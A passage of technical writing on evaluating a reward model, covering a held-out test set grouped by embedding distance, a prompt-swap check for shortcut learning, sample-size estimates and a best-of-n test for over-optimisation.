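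The test set should consist of new human comparisons on prompts from the product's users that don't appear in training. These prompts can be sorted by their embedding distance from the nearest labelled prompt and split into equal near, middle and far groups. If relevant unlabelled prompts help the reward model generalise, the gain should persist in the far group. A gain in the near group with a loss in the far group would suggest that the model has spread a shortcut or applied chat preferences to law and code. Swapping the prompts, as Mao and colleagues did, would help distinguish these two causes, because a model that relies on a shortcut keeps the same reward margins between responses when the prompt changes.

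The test set has to be fairly large. If two versions disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 2,000 pairs, or 6,000 in total to detect it within each of the three groups. Several people should judge at least some of the pairs, so that the developer can compare the predicted probabilities with the split of opinion in each group of users.

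The test should also check for over-optimisation by using each reward model to select the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses to the same test prompts. People should then compare the selected responses without knowing which reward model selected them.
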